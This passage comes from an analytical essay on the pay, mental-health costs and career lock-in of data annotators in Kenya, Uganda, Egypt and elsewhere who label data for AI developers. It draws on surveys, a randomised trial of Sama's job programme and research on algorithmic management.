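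It is also unclear how much of the gap Sama's owners and managers kept. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), a study led by researchers at Essex and Oxford, describes a large transfer of value from Sama's labellers to its senior managers and investors. It cites a Glassdoor estimate that directors in North America earned more than $300,000 a year, 125 times a labeller's salary, and notes that investors had put $70 million into the company in one funding round. These figures show that some people earned a lot from Sama, or hoped to, but they don't give its profit margin. The study also describes fierce competition among vendors, in which small differences in cost can move a contract to another continent.

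This competition matters because a vendor with thin margins may be passing the value on to its clients. Silva found vendors that depended on a single client for between 14% and 48% of their revenue, while the largest technology companies spread their orders over many vendors. TELUS Digital has warned that losing major contracts, or having fewer and larger clients, could force its prices down. We can't tell from the OpenAI contracts how much of the value the developer captured, because $12.50 is what OpenAI paid and there is no figure for what it gained.

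### Pay and the cost of living

A living wage is the pay for a normal working week that lets a worker and her family live decently where they are. The Anker method, which Sama uses, includes the cost of food, water, housing, schooling, health care, transport and clothing, plus an allowance for unexpected events. That allowance makes a living wage a good measure here, because a worker who cannot cover an unexpected bill is likely to end up in debt.

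Muldoon and colleagues tested Sama's claim to pay such a wage. In April and May 2023 they held 46 interviews with workers and managers at two centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, in northern Uganda. Sama selected most of the interviewees and lent its meeting rooms, so the team also spoke to current and former employees it had found without the company's help. The work was mainly labelling images, so this is evidence about data labelling in general.

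Two more recent surveys are broader. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025 for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. Most labelled data, half also moderated content, and 33 checked users' preferences, for example in chatbots. Of these tasks, checking preferences is the closest to human feedback. *Data Work in Egypt* covers people who do small tasks on platforms, from annotation to testing apps.

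| Workers | Evidence | Reported pay | Local yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, toxic text, 2021–22 (Perrigo) | Payslips, documents and 4 interviews | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax | $1.52 an hour, minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist |
| Kenya, mostly images, 2023 (Muldoon and colleagues) | Payslips and interviews, part of the 46 | 20,000 to 28,000 shillings a month, base pay | 27,469 shillings, Sama's living wage for 2022 |
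| Uganda, mostly images, 2023 (Muldoon and colleagues) | Same fieldwork | 620,000 to 800,000 Ugandan shillings a month, base pay | 819,495 Ugandan shillings, Sama's 2022 living wage for Gulu |
| Kenya, mixed data work, 2025 (Wilson and colleagues) | 134 survey responses | Most often $200 to $300 a month before tax | $540 a month, national average |
| Egypt, platform tasks (*Data Work in Egypt*) | 680 survey responses | $58.76 a month on average, for about 12 hours a week | $147 a month, minimum wage |

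Sama's base pay was often below the living wage its own staff had calculated. A senior manager said that every worker reached it once bonuses and benefits were added, but pay that depends on bonuses is hard to plan around. Some workers said that if they missed their targets, they had to stay late without pay or work five or six unpaid hours on Saturday. Five unpaid hours added to a 45-hour week reduce the effective hourly wage by 10%.

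Sama had defended its pay for the ChatGPT work in similar terms. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) reports that Sama told the news site Quartz it paid 26,600 to 40,000 shillings a month, more than double the minimum wage and well above a living wage. The bottom of that range is slightly below the living wage of 27,469 shillings that Sama's staff calculated for 2022. It may have been above the living wage for 2021, when the work began, because Kenyan living costs were rising fast.

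In the 2025 Kenyan survey, 62 of the 134 respondents reported earning less than $200 a month, roughly the dollar equivalent of Sama's living wage for 2022. Only one earned more than $500. Some of this low pay reflects short hours, since 28 respondents worked less than 30 hours a week. But even if all 28 were among the 62 lowest earners, the other 34, a quarter of the sample, earned less than $200 a month for at least 30 hours a week. The researchers recruited respondents through a data workers' collective's messaging channel, which workers with grievances may be more likely to join, so the survey is good evidence that such pay exists but weaker evidence of how common it is.

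In Egypt, by contrast, low monthly earnings seem to come more from short hours than from the hourly rate. The average worker earned $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the national average of $1.01. Forty hours a week at that rate would bring in about $210 a month, well above the minimum wage. But workers spent only about 12 hours a week on the platforms, and their monthly earnings fluctuated widely. Nearly half of those who reported the previous month's earnings had made less than $30, while 4% had made more than $300.

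Getting paid can also be slow and expensive. One Egyptian worker described waiting 39 days for the platform Clickworker to send her earnings to PayPal, and then until the start of the next month for them to reach her card. Okolo and Tano (2024) note in *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* that international transfers add delays and fees, and that the fees take a larger share of a small payment.

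Appen told Silva that it had introduced rates equivalent to at least the local minimum wage, and Scale AI said that it had safeguards to the same effect. Fairwork assessed four of the vendors in Silva's count and found that two guaranteed a minimum wage and none guaranteed a living wage. Startups Magazine reported that eight of the 16 online work platforms in Fairwork's 2025 ratings had made 56 improvements since 2023, although most still fell short of Fairwork's minimum standards.

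Paying by the task makes these promises hard to check. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP article published in Dawn, describes a Venezuelan in Colombia who earned between 5 and 25 US cents a task on five platforms. Whether that meets a minimum wage depends on how long each task takes and whether the time she spends looking for the next one counts as work.

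Safety data work can pay better, however. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) reports that Tattle, an organisation in India, paid contributors to a safety benchmark (a set of test questions for AI models) 1,200 rupees an hour, or about $14. Many of these contributors were researchers, journalists, social workers or psychologists, so they probably had other sources of income. Okolo and Tano report that another Indian organisation, Karya, pays rural workers 20 times the minimum wage for data work and offers them royalties. Both cases show that a buyer or vendor can choose to pay much more, but they don't show that a vendor could do so while competing on price for OpenAI's business.

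### The same work in rich and poor countries

*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, offers the closest comparison by combining two news investigations into work on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour, while Kenyans doing what the report calls similar work for the same company earned less than $2.

A Kenyan labeller took home roughly 9 to 13% of the American contractor's $15 hourly wage, but the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama was 83% of that wage. The proper comparison would be with an American vendor's hourly price, which must have been higher than $15 to cover the vendor's costs. But that price would have to exceed $90 for OpenAI's percentage saving to match the percentage gap in wages. This is a rough test, since the work may not have been identical, but it suggests that OpenAI's saving accounts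 for only part of the difference between the two workers' pay, and that management, overheads and profit absorbed much of the rest.

A dollar also buys more in Nairobi than in New York. The pay gap is smaller when wages are compared with local legal minimums, but it remains. Silva reports that American raters working on Google's models through Appen won a rise in 2023 from $10 to $14.50 an hour, twice the federal minimum wage. The junior labellers in Kenya took home slightly less than the legal minimum for a Nairobi receptionist. That minimum is presumably a pre-tax figure, so comparing it with take-home pay slightly exaggerates the shortfall.

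Many buyers deliberately set pay by country, including academics who are trying to be fair. *GENDIS* (2026) had three people in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria annotate YouTube comments from their own country, and paid them at consultants' rates that varied by country. In *CrossNews-UA* (2025), annotators who compared news articles earned $1.12 an hour, in line with Ukraine's minimum wage. In *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), students at a university that pays in euros earned €18.30 an hour for annotating documents, over €6 above their country's minimum. The tasks differ, and Ukraine is not in the global South. But both of these last two teams took care over pay, and the students still earned at least sixteen times as much per hour as the annotators in *CrossNews-UA*.

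Pay for human feedback can also depend on where the worker lives. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human comparisons of chatbot answers, used annotators hired through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Translated commits to paying at least the local minimum wage, so it can pay less for an equally good comparison in a poorer country.

Employers can reasonably argue that pay should differ between countries because people in cheaper cities need fewer dollars for the same standard of living. But this is a poor defence of pay below the local living wage, which already takes local prices into account.

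### Harm as a cost the workers bear

If a job pays a worker $240 a month but leaves her unable to sleep, she receives less from it than her payslip shows. Heeks calls this cost-shifting.

All four Sama employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage of sexual content. The workers had a right to see counsellors, but said sessions were rare because managers wanted them to be more productive. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available to individuals and groups at any time.

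To compensate for the unpleasantness of explicit content, Sama paid labellers a bonus of about $70 a month, or about 37 cents an hour over 21 nine-hour shifts. Over five months, a labeller would have received $350 in bonuses. If the work later made her too ill to earn for two months, she would lose about $480 in salary and bonus, even before paying for treatment. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so any figure subtracted from the wage to account for it would be a guess. But a bonus that looks generous beside a $170 monthly salary could easily fail to cover the harm.

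If workers could readily turn down disturbing material, employers would have to pay more to get it labelled. Wilson and colleagues looked for this extra pay. Sixty of their 134 respondents saw graphic content every day and 25 every other day, while 45 never did. Respondents who saw more of it did not consistently earn more, even after the researchers accounted for working hours and experience. This is some evidence that many workers receive nothing extra for the risk. But most of the survey's pay bands were $100 wide, so it could easily have missed a bonus the size of Sama's.

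Research on psychological harm deals mostly with content moderators. The studies that Wilson and colleagues review found high stress, secondary trauma (symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering) and symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress disorder. GIZ adds anxiety, depression, insomnia and physical complaints such as chronic fatigue, back and wrist pain, eye strain and hair loss. Its report draws on other research and on consultations with organisers, researchers and journalists in Africa and Asia. It describes symptoms that workers reported, not diagnoses, and does not show how many moderators have them or how moderators compare with similar people in other office jobs.

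The accounts from Sama's labellers of toxic text closely resemble those of moderators. However, moderators often see images and video, which may be harder to bear than text, or at least harder to skim.

Less is known about red-teamers. AFP describes American lawsuits against Scale AI in which workers said they had to discuss suicide, poisoning and murder with a chatbot. Scale AI would not comment on the cases, but said it warns people about sensitive topics, lets them stop at any time, and offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline. Research on moderators gives good reason to worry about red-teamers' exposure to such material, but it cannot show how people are affected by spending the day writing questions a murderer might ask.

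Some people who compare chatbot answers see little or nothing disturbing. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the researchers removed harmful and illegal content, profanity and biased material beforehand. Developers cannot do this when they want annotators to judge dangerous answers, so safety comparisons are probably more disturbing than ordinary ranking but less so than toxic-text labelling. Physical strain and time pressure can affect anyone who annotates all day, whatever the content. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper report about a rater of Google's Gemini whose time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. For a rater on an hourly wage, that would also halve the pay for each task.

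### What a label is worth to the developer

A developer could accept all of this and still deny that it captures much value from annotators. A label is almost useless without a model to train. The developer supplies the model, the chips and the engineers, and loses its money if the product fails. On this view, the value comes from the developer's capital, and the annotator sells a simple service at the market price.

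This objection does rule out some popular comparisons. For example, OpenAI said it paid Sama about $150,000 in total, and when Perrigo's article appeared, OpenAI was reportedly in talks that would value it at $29 billion. Comparing these figures doesn't show how much of the $29 billion the labels created.

The value of the workers' labels is hard to measure by what would be lost without them. The filter would work just as well without any one labelled passage, so each label was worth almost nothing by itself, but without all of them there would be no filter. According to Perrigo, GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, had been difficult to sell because it was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. The labels together may therefore have been worth a great deal. But the product also needed chips. If a product worth $100 needs both labels and chips, removing either loses the whole $100, so the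 two contributions seem to add up to $200.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, avoids this double counting. Each contributor gets the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. With one developer and one labeller, both necessary, each gets $50. If there is a second labeller who could do the same job just as well, the developer's share rises to about $67 and each labeller's falls to about $17, although the product is no better and needs no more work. In an actual market, the two labellers could also undercut each other until the wage fell to the least that either would accept.

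The example shows that the market price of a worker's labour depends partly on how easily the developer or vendor can replace her, so the objection is wrong to treat that price as a measure of what she contributes. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) makes a related argument that, because copying information costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price towards zero, and whoever can collect and process it on a large scale captures a disproportionate share of its value. Unlike other suppliers of information, annotators are usually paid for their time or for each task. But they generally have no claim on later uses of their labels, which Karya's royalties are meant to change.

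Prices in other parts of the industry also suggest that buyers will pay far more for human judgement when few people can supply it. AFP found that Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, was advertising $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, coding in Spanish or the Malay language. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* reported that, on 4 December 2026, advertised rates for training AI in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, for roles open to people in the United States. AITraining.jobs put the median across all its listings at $50 an hour, but only 18% of the jobs were open worldwide. These are advertised rates, and platforms may not offer many hours at them.

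None of this gives a figure for the developer gap. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists data's contribution to production among the field's open problems. OpenAI presumably expected Sama's service to be worth at least $12.50 an hour, or it would not have signed. A labeller's take-home pay was therefore at most 16% of the expected value of the service, which also included Sama's management and premises. By that measure, the labellers were exploited under Phillips's definition, unless the management and premises were worth several times as much as the labelling.

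The living-wage gap offers a way to judge whether the division was also disproportionate without first deciding how much the owners of capital deserve. One of the Kenyan payslips that Muldoon and colleagues saw showed base pay about $28 a month below Sama's living wage, or roughly 14 cents an hour over a normal working month. If clients paid around $12.50 an hour for that work, closing the gap would have added about 1% to the price. Sama raised base pay to the living wage within months of the fieldwork, which suggests that it could have afforded to do so earlier.

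## Who takes the work and what it does to their incomes

The strong form of adverse incorporation requires both that an annotator took the work because she had no better choice and that its terms help to keep her household poor. Her payslip cannot show whether either condition is met.

Most of the evidence on annotators' backgrounds and households comes from surveys of data workers in general, so it may only loosely describe the people who give safety feedback.

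### Young, educated and short of money

*Data Work in Egypt* has the fullest profile of the workers. Between May and September 2024, its researchers recruited respondents by posting tasks on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker, and 639 people completed the 133-question questionnaire. The researchers also held ten small focus groups.

About three-quarters of the respondents were men, 74% were between 18 and 34, and 59% were single. Nearly half had another job, usually full-time. Around 70% had at least a bachelor's degree, but only 81 of the 666 people who answered the question about their occupation worked in one that employers usually regard as high-skilled. Some people in the focus groups thought that hiding their qualifications might improve their chances of getting tasks. One asked, "Should I let go of my engineering degree and not mention it?" Women were twice as likely as men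 to have no other job. They also earned slightly less on the platforms, although they checked for new tasks more often.

The average respondent spent only about 12 hours a week on the platforms, but three-quarters said they depended on the money to pay their bills. For 47%, total household income was under 8,000 Egyptian pounds a month, or about $169. The average platform earnings of 2,793 pounds would make up 35% of an 8,000-pound household income.

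Most respondents had used their platforms for less than seven months, so these households' low incomes are probably more a cause of the platform work than a result of it. Some respondents may have been doing data work for longer, since people move between platforms. The survey also missed anyone who had already left, whether for a better job or out of frustration.

In Kenya, data work looks more like a settled occupation. Of the 134 people Wilson and colleagues surveyed, 57 were women and most were between 20 and 40. Seventy reported four to six years of experience, the most common range. The researchers recruited through a collective that newcomers may be less likely to join, so the typical Kenyan data worker may have less experience than those surveyed.

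Latin American data workers also tend to be disadvantaged despite high levels of education, according to *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025), which drew on questionnaires and interviews with 220 workers in Argentina, 477 in Brazil and 214 in Venezuela. The disadvantage differs between countries. According to *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), almost two-thirds of Brazilian data workers are women, and their family incomes are about 30% below those of the general population. Mothers, low-wage workers and people with interrupted careers are over-represented. In Venezuela, an economic collapse in the mid-2010s impoverished much of the country, including many people with degrees. So many Venezuelans then joined international platforms that they made up nearly 75% of the workforce on some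 of them.

Brazilian data workers are likely to be worse off than their neighbours, but Venezuelan data workers may not be. The work presumably goes to both groups because they accept rates that few people in California would consider.

### Whether they had a better choice

Among the Egyptian respondents, 83% said their main reason for working on the platforms was financial necessity. This is weaker evidence of constrained entry than it seems, because many people with good alternatives, such as dentists, would also say they work out of financial necessity. Judging whether entry was constrained requires knowing what else these people could have done, which surveys rarely cover.

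Individual cases provide limited evidence. In early 2023 the news site Context interviewed data workers in several countries. Dinesh Raj, an Indian with an engineering degree, had struggled to find a well-paid job and spent about four years doing tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. He called the work "better than nothing". Anu K had a master's degree but lived in a small town in Kerala with few jobs for women, and she had been at home with her child until an annotation company opened nearby. She earned about $220 a month and was delighted with the job, particularly its daytime hours.

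Anu's case meets the condition of constrained entry even though she is happy, because the condition concerns a person's choices and she had few. The founder of another Indian annotation company, Tika Data, told Context that he had cut costs by setting up in small towns and villages. He described $183 to $305 a month as a very good salary in a village, where women had few other opportunities. He meant this as a point in the company's favour, and it may be one, but it also suggests that wages can be low there partly because women have few other places to work.

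Household duties make choices harder to classify. In Egypt, a preference for working from home was another important motive after money. That survey answer covers people who really do prefer to work at home, people who have nobody else to look after their children, and people for whom the journey to an office is too long or unsafe.

An Egyptian with a full-time job who labels data in the evenings does so because his main job pays too little, not because he would otherwise be unemployed. Any blame for the low pay belongs mainly with the employer at that job. Constrained entry is therefore well supported for some groups, such as educated women in small Indian towns and Venezuelans after the collapse, but less certain for people who use the platforms to top up a salary.

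### Can a graduate be chronically poor?

The degrees count against the strong form. Someone has to pay for a student's food and rent for years, so graduates are less likely to come from the poorest families. A degree also tends to raise earnings later in life, and most of the Egyptian respondents were under 35, so their low incomes could be temporary. On this view, many annotators are frustrated members of the middle class who may have good reason to complain about their pay but are not in chronic poverty.

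Phillips studied farm workers in Brazil whom government inspectors had freed from what Brazilian law calls "slave labour", a category that includes degrading conditions and debts that stop a worker from leaving. These workers came from poor regions, but they often weren't the poorest people there. Landowners wanted young men fit enough for extremely heavy work, which ruled out many of the worst off. Welfare programmes were aimed at the very poorest, so these men were more likely to miss out on help and depended more on precarious jobs.

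AI vendors also select workers, but for English and computer skills rather than physical strength. If the most severely exploited workers in Brazil were often not the poorest, then incorporation may also harm annotators, even though they aren't the poorest people in Cairo or Nairobi.

This answers an objection about income, but the objection about education is harder to answer. Of the Brazilian workers freed between 2003 and 2009, 68% were illiterate or had no more than four years of schooling, and Phillips concludes that a lack of education was a key reason they were vulnerable. Egyptian graduates are educated, so her evidence, if anything, makes their position harder to explain. The claim about missing out on welfare is also untested for annotators, though 59% of the Egyptian respondents had health insurance, which suggests that many had at least some protection.

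A better reply is that a degree is worth only what local employers will pay for it. An engineer in a country with very few engineering jobs can be poor, and may stay poor if the jobs don't come back. This fits Hickey and du Toit's argument that exclusion from one part of the economy pushes people to accept bad terms in another. But it doesn't show that annotation keeps her poor, since a shortage of engineering jobs would hurt her whether or not she labelled data.

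The objection doesn't apply to everyone, either. In Brazil, *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* found as many data workers with only a secondary education as with a degree. Sama has deliberately hired people with less education and money. It told Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, that it recruited trainees from low-income communities in Nairobi, Kampala and Gulu. It also said that for most of them, the training course or the work that followed was their first experience of formal work.

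### What a labelling job did for applicants in Nairobi

A badly paid job can still be the best one a person can get. A Nigerian rater told Context that the work was exhausting and the overtime unpaid, but his payslip for January 2023 showed 127,500 naira, about four times the national minimum wage. John Anthony Abayari, an annotator in the Philippines, started on 12,000 pesos a month in 2019 and was making about 40,000 by early 2023. If the alternative was unemployment or a worse job, annotation may have made these workers less poor.

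The effect of annotation work on people's incomes is the difference between what they earn with the job and what they would have earned without it. Comparing their pay with the minimum wage can't establish this difference, because someone with good English and a degree might have earned more than the minimum anyway. A randomised trial comes close to measuring it by letting chance decide who gets the opportunity.

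Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) ran such a trial with Sama, then called Samasource, and reported it in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*. The participants were 1,115 applicants to Sama's free ten-day course in digital skills. They were between 18 and 35, had finished secondary school and spoke English. Half were women, and about 60% were unemployed.

The researchers randomly assigned 281 applicants to a comparison group, which got neither the course nor a referral. Another 286 took the course but could not apply for jobs at Sama's Nairobi centre. The remaining 548 got the course and a referral to the centre, where staff tagged images and classified data for clients such as Google and Walmart. The referred applicants still had to pass an interview, and about half eventually worked there. The researchers telephoned everyone after about 16 months and again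 about two and a half years after the start.

By the later survey, the people with referrals were doing considerably better. The savings figures come from a summary of the trial, J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*:

| Outcome after about 2.5 years | Comparison group | Difference for the group with training and a referral |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings | 13,440 shillings | +4,973 shillings (37%) |
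| Unemployment | 30% | −10 percentage points |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | +6.0 (22%) |
| Has a savings account | 49.4% | +11 percentage points |
| Amount saved | 13,131 shillings | +7,724 shillings (59%) |

Women gained more than men. Their earnings were 60% higher than those of women in the comparison group, while the men's were 26% higher.

The 37% is an average over everyone with a referral, including the half who never worked at Sama. If the whole gain came from the jobs, the effect on each person hired was about twice as large:

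4,973 / 0.50 ≈ 9,950 shillings a month

Some of the gain may have come from the course. People who took it without a referral earned 2,033 shillings more than the comparison group, although this difference was small enough to be chance. Subtracting it first gives a lower estimate:

(4,973 − 2,033) / 0.50 ≈ 5,900 shillings a month

Even the lower figure is 44% of what the comparison group earned.

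Much of the improvement came from having more work. Hours rose by 22% and earnings by 37%, so average earnings divided by average hours rose by only about 12%. This fits the exclusion view rather well, since many of these applicants were poor because they had no job, and getting one helped. The course alone helped much less. After 16 months, people who had taken it without a referral were doing slightly worse than the comparison group on some measures. Atkin and colleagues suspect that they were holding out for technical jobs. If so, some young people in Nairobi preferred to stay unemployed for a while in the hope of getting work like this.

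The savings matter even more, because adverse incorporation is supposed to prevent them. The referred group built up more savings than people who never had the opportunity. Because Sama's staff could work from home, the referred group's incomes also held steady after Kenya's first Covid restrictions in March 2020, while the comparison group's fell. This is some of the security that Wood says poor households give up their prospects to get.

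The benefit also lasted after people left. At the later survey, former Sama employees were earning roughly 8,200 shillings a month more than the comparison group. The researchers suggest that experience at Sama was valuable elsewhere, or that it let people be choosier about their next job. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because passing the interview and leaving Sama were not random, and people with better prospects may have been more likely to do both.

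### How far the trial's result carries

The trial is good evidence that a job at Sama raised incomes, but the jobs were unusually good for data work. The average salary, including benefits, was $301 a month, which the researchers put at about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. Staff had health care and a pension, and entry-level employees stayed for 25 months on average. An Egyptian who spends 12 hours a week looking for tasks on Clickworker has nothing comparable, so the trial does not show that platform work produces the same gains.

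The trial also covered different work. It studied image tagging from 2017 to 2020, before Sama's staff labelled toxic text for ChatGPT. If reading such text makes some people too ill to work, their later earnings could fall, and the trial would not have detected this.

At 16 months, the response rate in the referred group was about 30 percentage points lower than in the comparison group, partly because people with jobs were harder to reach by phone. The researchers therefore advise caution about those results. For the later survey, they called outside working hours and about 85% of each group responded, so the figures in the table are more trustworthy.

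The trial's biggest limitation here is that it compared having the job with not having it, whereas the strong form of the adverse incorporation argument depends on comparing it with the same job on better terms. Everyone Sama hired worked on roughly the same terms, so the trial could not show whether higher pay would have lifted more families out of poverty, or lifted them further. The results in the table are therefore consistent with the view that annotation reproduces poverty.

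If a job raises earnings, savings and later wages, it is odd to say that it "reproduces poverty" unless the workers' households are still poor afterwards and better terms would have changed that. Higher earnings don't rule this out, but it needs evidence, and the trial's main results concern individual earnings and savings rather than whether households crossed a poverty line.

### What proof would look like

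A study of rural Bangladesh shows how much work such proof takes. *Casting the Net Wide and Deep* (Davis and Baulch, 2012) describes how researchers returned in 2006 and 2007 to 1,907 households in 102 villages that earlier surveys had covered, some as far back as 1994. They lost only about 6% of the households. They compared each household's spending with the poverty line at both dates to see which had escaped poverty, fallen into it, stayed poor or stayed out of it.

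This shows who stayed poor but not why. The team therefore chose households from all four groups and collected the life histories of 293 people in 161 of them. Where possible, they interviewed a man and a woman from the same household separately, which let them check each account against the other. They drew a diagram of each life, rated the person's wellbeing at different points on a five-point scale, and asked how things might have gone if an important event had not happened. The interviews revealed causes that a spending survey could easily miss, such as dowries and unequal power.

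The two methods also corrected each other. *Poverty dynamics and life trajectories in rural Bangladesh*, which reports early results from the same project, found fewer moves into and out of poverty in the life histories than in the survey. The reasons seem to include measurement error, large one-off expenses and the interviewers' use of a higher poverty line, based more on how people compared with others. For example, a family that borrows heavily for a wedding can look richer in that year's spending figures while it is going into debt. A survey of annotators' monthly earnings could be similarly misleading if it happened to take place during a good project.

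In *Social exclusion and adverse incorporation in rural Bangladesh*, Davis (2011) then used the 293 interviews to examine adverse incorporation directly. He focused on marriage and dowry, and on health and medical care, and found that gender was central to both. This matters for studies of annotators, since a dowry or a hospital bill might keep a labeller's family poor for ten years, and a researcher who asked only about her job would probably blame the job. In *Passing on poverty* (2011), Davis found that some people did escape their parents' poverty through business or salaried work, but he called them "the fortunate few".

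A comparable study of annotators would begin when people applied for the work and include applicants who didn't get it. It would follow everyone for years, including those who quit, and record what their households spent, owned and owed. Researchers could then use life histories to check for the links that the theory predicts, such as a late payment leading to a loan that forced a worker to accept the next bad contract. They might instead find that a worker took the next contract because she liked the work and had paid off her debts with her earnings from the last one.

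Existing research covers only parts of this. The Nairobi trial followed incomes for only just long enough to count as several years, with two surveys after the start. Tubaro and colleagues sent a follow-up questionnaire to earlier respondents in spring 2022, a little over a year after the first, to check whether the pandemic had distorted their results. Participants in the Egyptian and Kenyan surveys answered questions only once. The International Growth Centre's *Matching digital service export jobs in Kenya* describes a newer trial that may add something. It randomises which applicants a recruitment agency shortlists for remote jobs with foreign firms, to measure the effect on earnings, skills and later careers. However, it covers digital services in general, and it too compares people who get a job with people who don't.

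To test the effect of the terms themselves, researchers would need to compare workers whose terms improved with similar workers whose terms stayed the same. For example, when Sama raised its base pay to the living wage in 2023, a researcher could have followed its employees' debts and savings for a few years alongside those of annotators at a vendor that had not raised pay. If the families at Sama had escaped poverty and the others had not, that would have been much better evidence for the strong form than another survey showing that annotators are badly paid.

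## Why workers stay and why pay stays low

Nobody has followed annotators' households long enough to show whether the terms of the work keep them poor. It is easier to check for blocked advance, meaning whether those terms hinder workers' advancement at all.

### Four ways to be locked in

An annotator can be locked in to a vendor, an occupation, a pay tier or poverty. She is locked in to a vendor if she would lose too much by leaving, perhaps because she has built up a good record there. She is locked in to the occupation if she can change vendors but can't find any other kind of work. She is locked in to a low pay tier if she can't get the better-paid annotation work that others do, however good she is. And she is locked in to poverty if her household stays poor whatever job she has.

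One kind of lock-in can exist without the others. A woman in Alexandria might leave one platform for another, then a year later give up annotation for a shop job at the same pay. She would have been free to leave both the platform and the occupation, but she would still be poor. A team leader at a good vendor, by contrast, might live comfortably but be tied to it for ten years because no rival would match her salary.

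*Data Work in Egypt* found that workers move easily between platforms and feel little attachment to any of them. This is evidence against vendor lock-in, but it doesn't show that these workers could leave annotation or that the next platform pays better. They may still be blocked from advancing, because that depends mainly on whether they can reach a better tier or a better occupation.

### When software does the managing

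Several of the possible barriers come from algorithmic management, which the Aapti Institute, a research organisation, described in a 2026 report for GIZ. A platform may check a worker's identity and location and ask her to complete qualifying tasks. It then sends her a queue of tasks or lets her pick from a list, and software records her speed, accuracy and sometimes her mouse movements or webcam feed. If her numbers fall below a target, she may lose a bonus, get a warning or lose her account.

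People still make some of these decisions. At one firm, staff assigned the tasks, and one worker under strain was able to ask a supervisor for a lighter load. The report draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three consultations about data work and content moderation in Africa and Asia, so it is better evidence of what vendors do than of how many follow a given practice.

Buyers of data work can use software to measure workers without getting to know them. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 people who buy data work for AI for *The Problems with Proxies* (2024). Most of the buying was through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where buyers post small tasks for registered workers. The buyers often called the data good and complained about bad workers when it disappointed them, but none described an individual worker as good. Buyers who have never noticed a good worker are unlikely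 to offer that worker a better job.

### Experience that doesn't count elsewhere

Buyers on Mechanical Turk can reject work, and the share they accept becomes the worker's approval rating. Many buyers use this rating to decide who may take their tasks. Of the buyers Rothschild and colleagues interviewed, one looked for a rating above 95%, another for at least 98% and another for 99%. Some also wanted workers to have completed a minimum number of tasks, ranging from 50 to 1,000.

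Thresholds like these are hard on beginners. A worker with one rejection in her first 20 tasks has a rating of 95%. She needs 30 more acceptances in a row to reach 98%, and a total of 80 to reach 99%. The rejection may not have been her fault, because some buyers have rejected good work to avoid paying for it.

Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, describe similar pressure in Bangladesh. They interviewed 34 people in the platform industry over eight months of fieldwork. Fifteen did annotation, and many of the others were designers, writers or web developers, so much of the evidence concerns online freelancing in general. Clients on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, often think four stars is a kind review, but one worker said that anything below five does real damage. Another worker's ranking dropped after a family holiday. Some workers take on many small, badly paid tasks to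 build up their ratings.

Workers normally can't take their ratings to another platform. Someone with 5,000 approved tasks on one platform starts with none on the next, so ratings should tie experienced workers to a platform more tightly than new workers. Most of the Egyptian respondents had spent less than seven months on their platforms and had little to lose by leaving, which may be why they moved so easily. There is good evidence that ratings control access to work, but none of these studies measured how many people stay on a platform to protect a rating.

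Confidentiality agreements can also make a worker's experience worthless by forbidding her to mention it. An employer who can't see what an applicant has done will tend to pay her as a beginner. Rahman and Sultana recorded 14 cases in which clients strictly limited what workers could say about finished jobs. Six participants were pressured to sign confidentiality agreements, and eight were threatened with legal action for including past work in their portfolios. Clients offered nine participants extra money to stay anonymous, which suggests that both sides thought credit for the work was worth something.

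Secrecy is easier to justify in safety work than in other data work, because a developer could reasonably object to a red-teamer's CV explaining how she got a model to describe a poison. But a reference could confirm that she did the job well for a year without revealing anything dangerous. In the Nairobi trial, former Sama employees went on to earn more than the comparison group. Naming an employer may therefore help workers even when the details of their work stay secret, but a freelancer who has worked only for an anonymous client has no employer to name.

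### Getting in, getting paid and getting thrown out

According to the Aapti Institute, workers may have to complete unpaid qualifying tasks even when the work pays little. Suppose a test takes four hours and the project pays $1.22 an hour, the Egyptian average. If the project provides 100 hours of work, the test reduces the worker's effective pay to $1.17 an hour. If it provides only ten hours, effective pay falls to 87 cents. Having to take a new test at each vendor therefore discourages workers from switching, and it lowers effective pay most for those whose projects are short.

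Some workers also pay for training. Thirteen of the Bangladeshi participants thought platforms unfairly favoured people who had bought the platforms' own certificates, and five had fallen for scam training programmes. Communications Workers of America lists similar problems for data workers in the United States, including unpaid training, waiting for work and losing access to it.

Platforms can also make it hard for workers to collect their money. If a platform pays out only above a minimum balance, a worker who leaves before reaching it loses what she has earned. Many of the Egyptian respondents had earned less than $10 in three months, so even a $10 minimum would hold back all their pay for that period. One respondent couldn't open a bank account that worked with PayPal and had to get a post-office card, which cost 120 Egyptian pounds, or about $2.50. That is a small part of the average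 platform income of $59 a month, but at least about a quarter of what those low earners made in three months. To get their money, 120 respondents used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates.

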